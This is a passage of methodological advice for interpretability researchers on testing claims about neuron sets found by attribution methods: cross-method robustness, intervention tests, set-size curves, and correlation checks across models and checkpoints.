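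If only the neurons shared across methods have an effect, researchers have good grounds for saying those neurons matter. If each group has an effect, they should describe what they found as one working set among several. They can call the set necessary only if the behaviour disappears without it, and unique only if a search among the remaining neurons finds no substitute.

For a claim about a pattern, whether the pattern recurs across methods matters more than how much the lists of neurons overlap. Researchers should recompute the same quantity, such as the share of neurons in each third of the network or the overlap between tasks, with each method and at several thresholds. In the refusal experiment, this check would have ruled out a general claim about early or late layers. To claim that two tasks use separate neurons, researchers also need a method that can find neurons active on both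 prompts of a pair.

An intervention can then test the pattern directly. If a behaviour depends mainly on the middle layers, replacing random neurons there should harm that behaviour more than replacing the same number elsewhere, after subtracting the harm to unrelated tasks. If the claim is about the number of neurons, researchers should plot the effect against set size for each attribution method and report the range of sizes needed to reach, for example, 80% of the full effect.

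When researchers correlate a neuron measure with performance, they should calculate the measure with both attribution methods for every model, checkpoint or language, and report both correlations. They should also report how strongly the two measures correlate across the same data points, since this limits how far the two results can differ. Finally, they should estimate each measure's reliability, because noise could explain a weaker correlation.

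Researchers should then recompute the correlations without each model in turn and, for checkpoints, with changes between checkpoints instead of raw values. To claim that the neurons cause the capability, they also need to intervene in several of the models. Replacing the shared neurons should harm transfer most in the models that share the most neurons, and should harm it more than performance in the original language.
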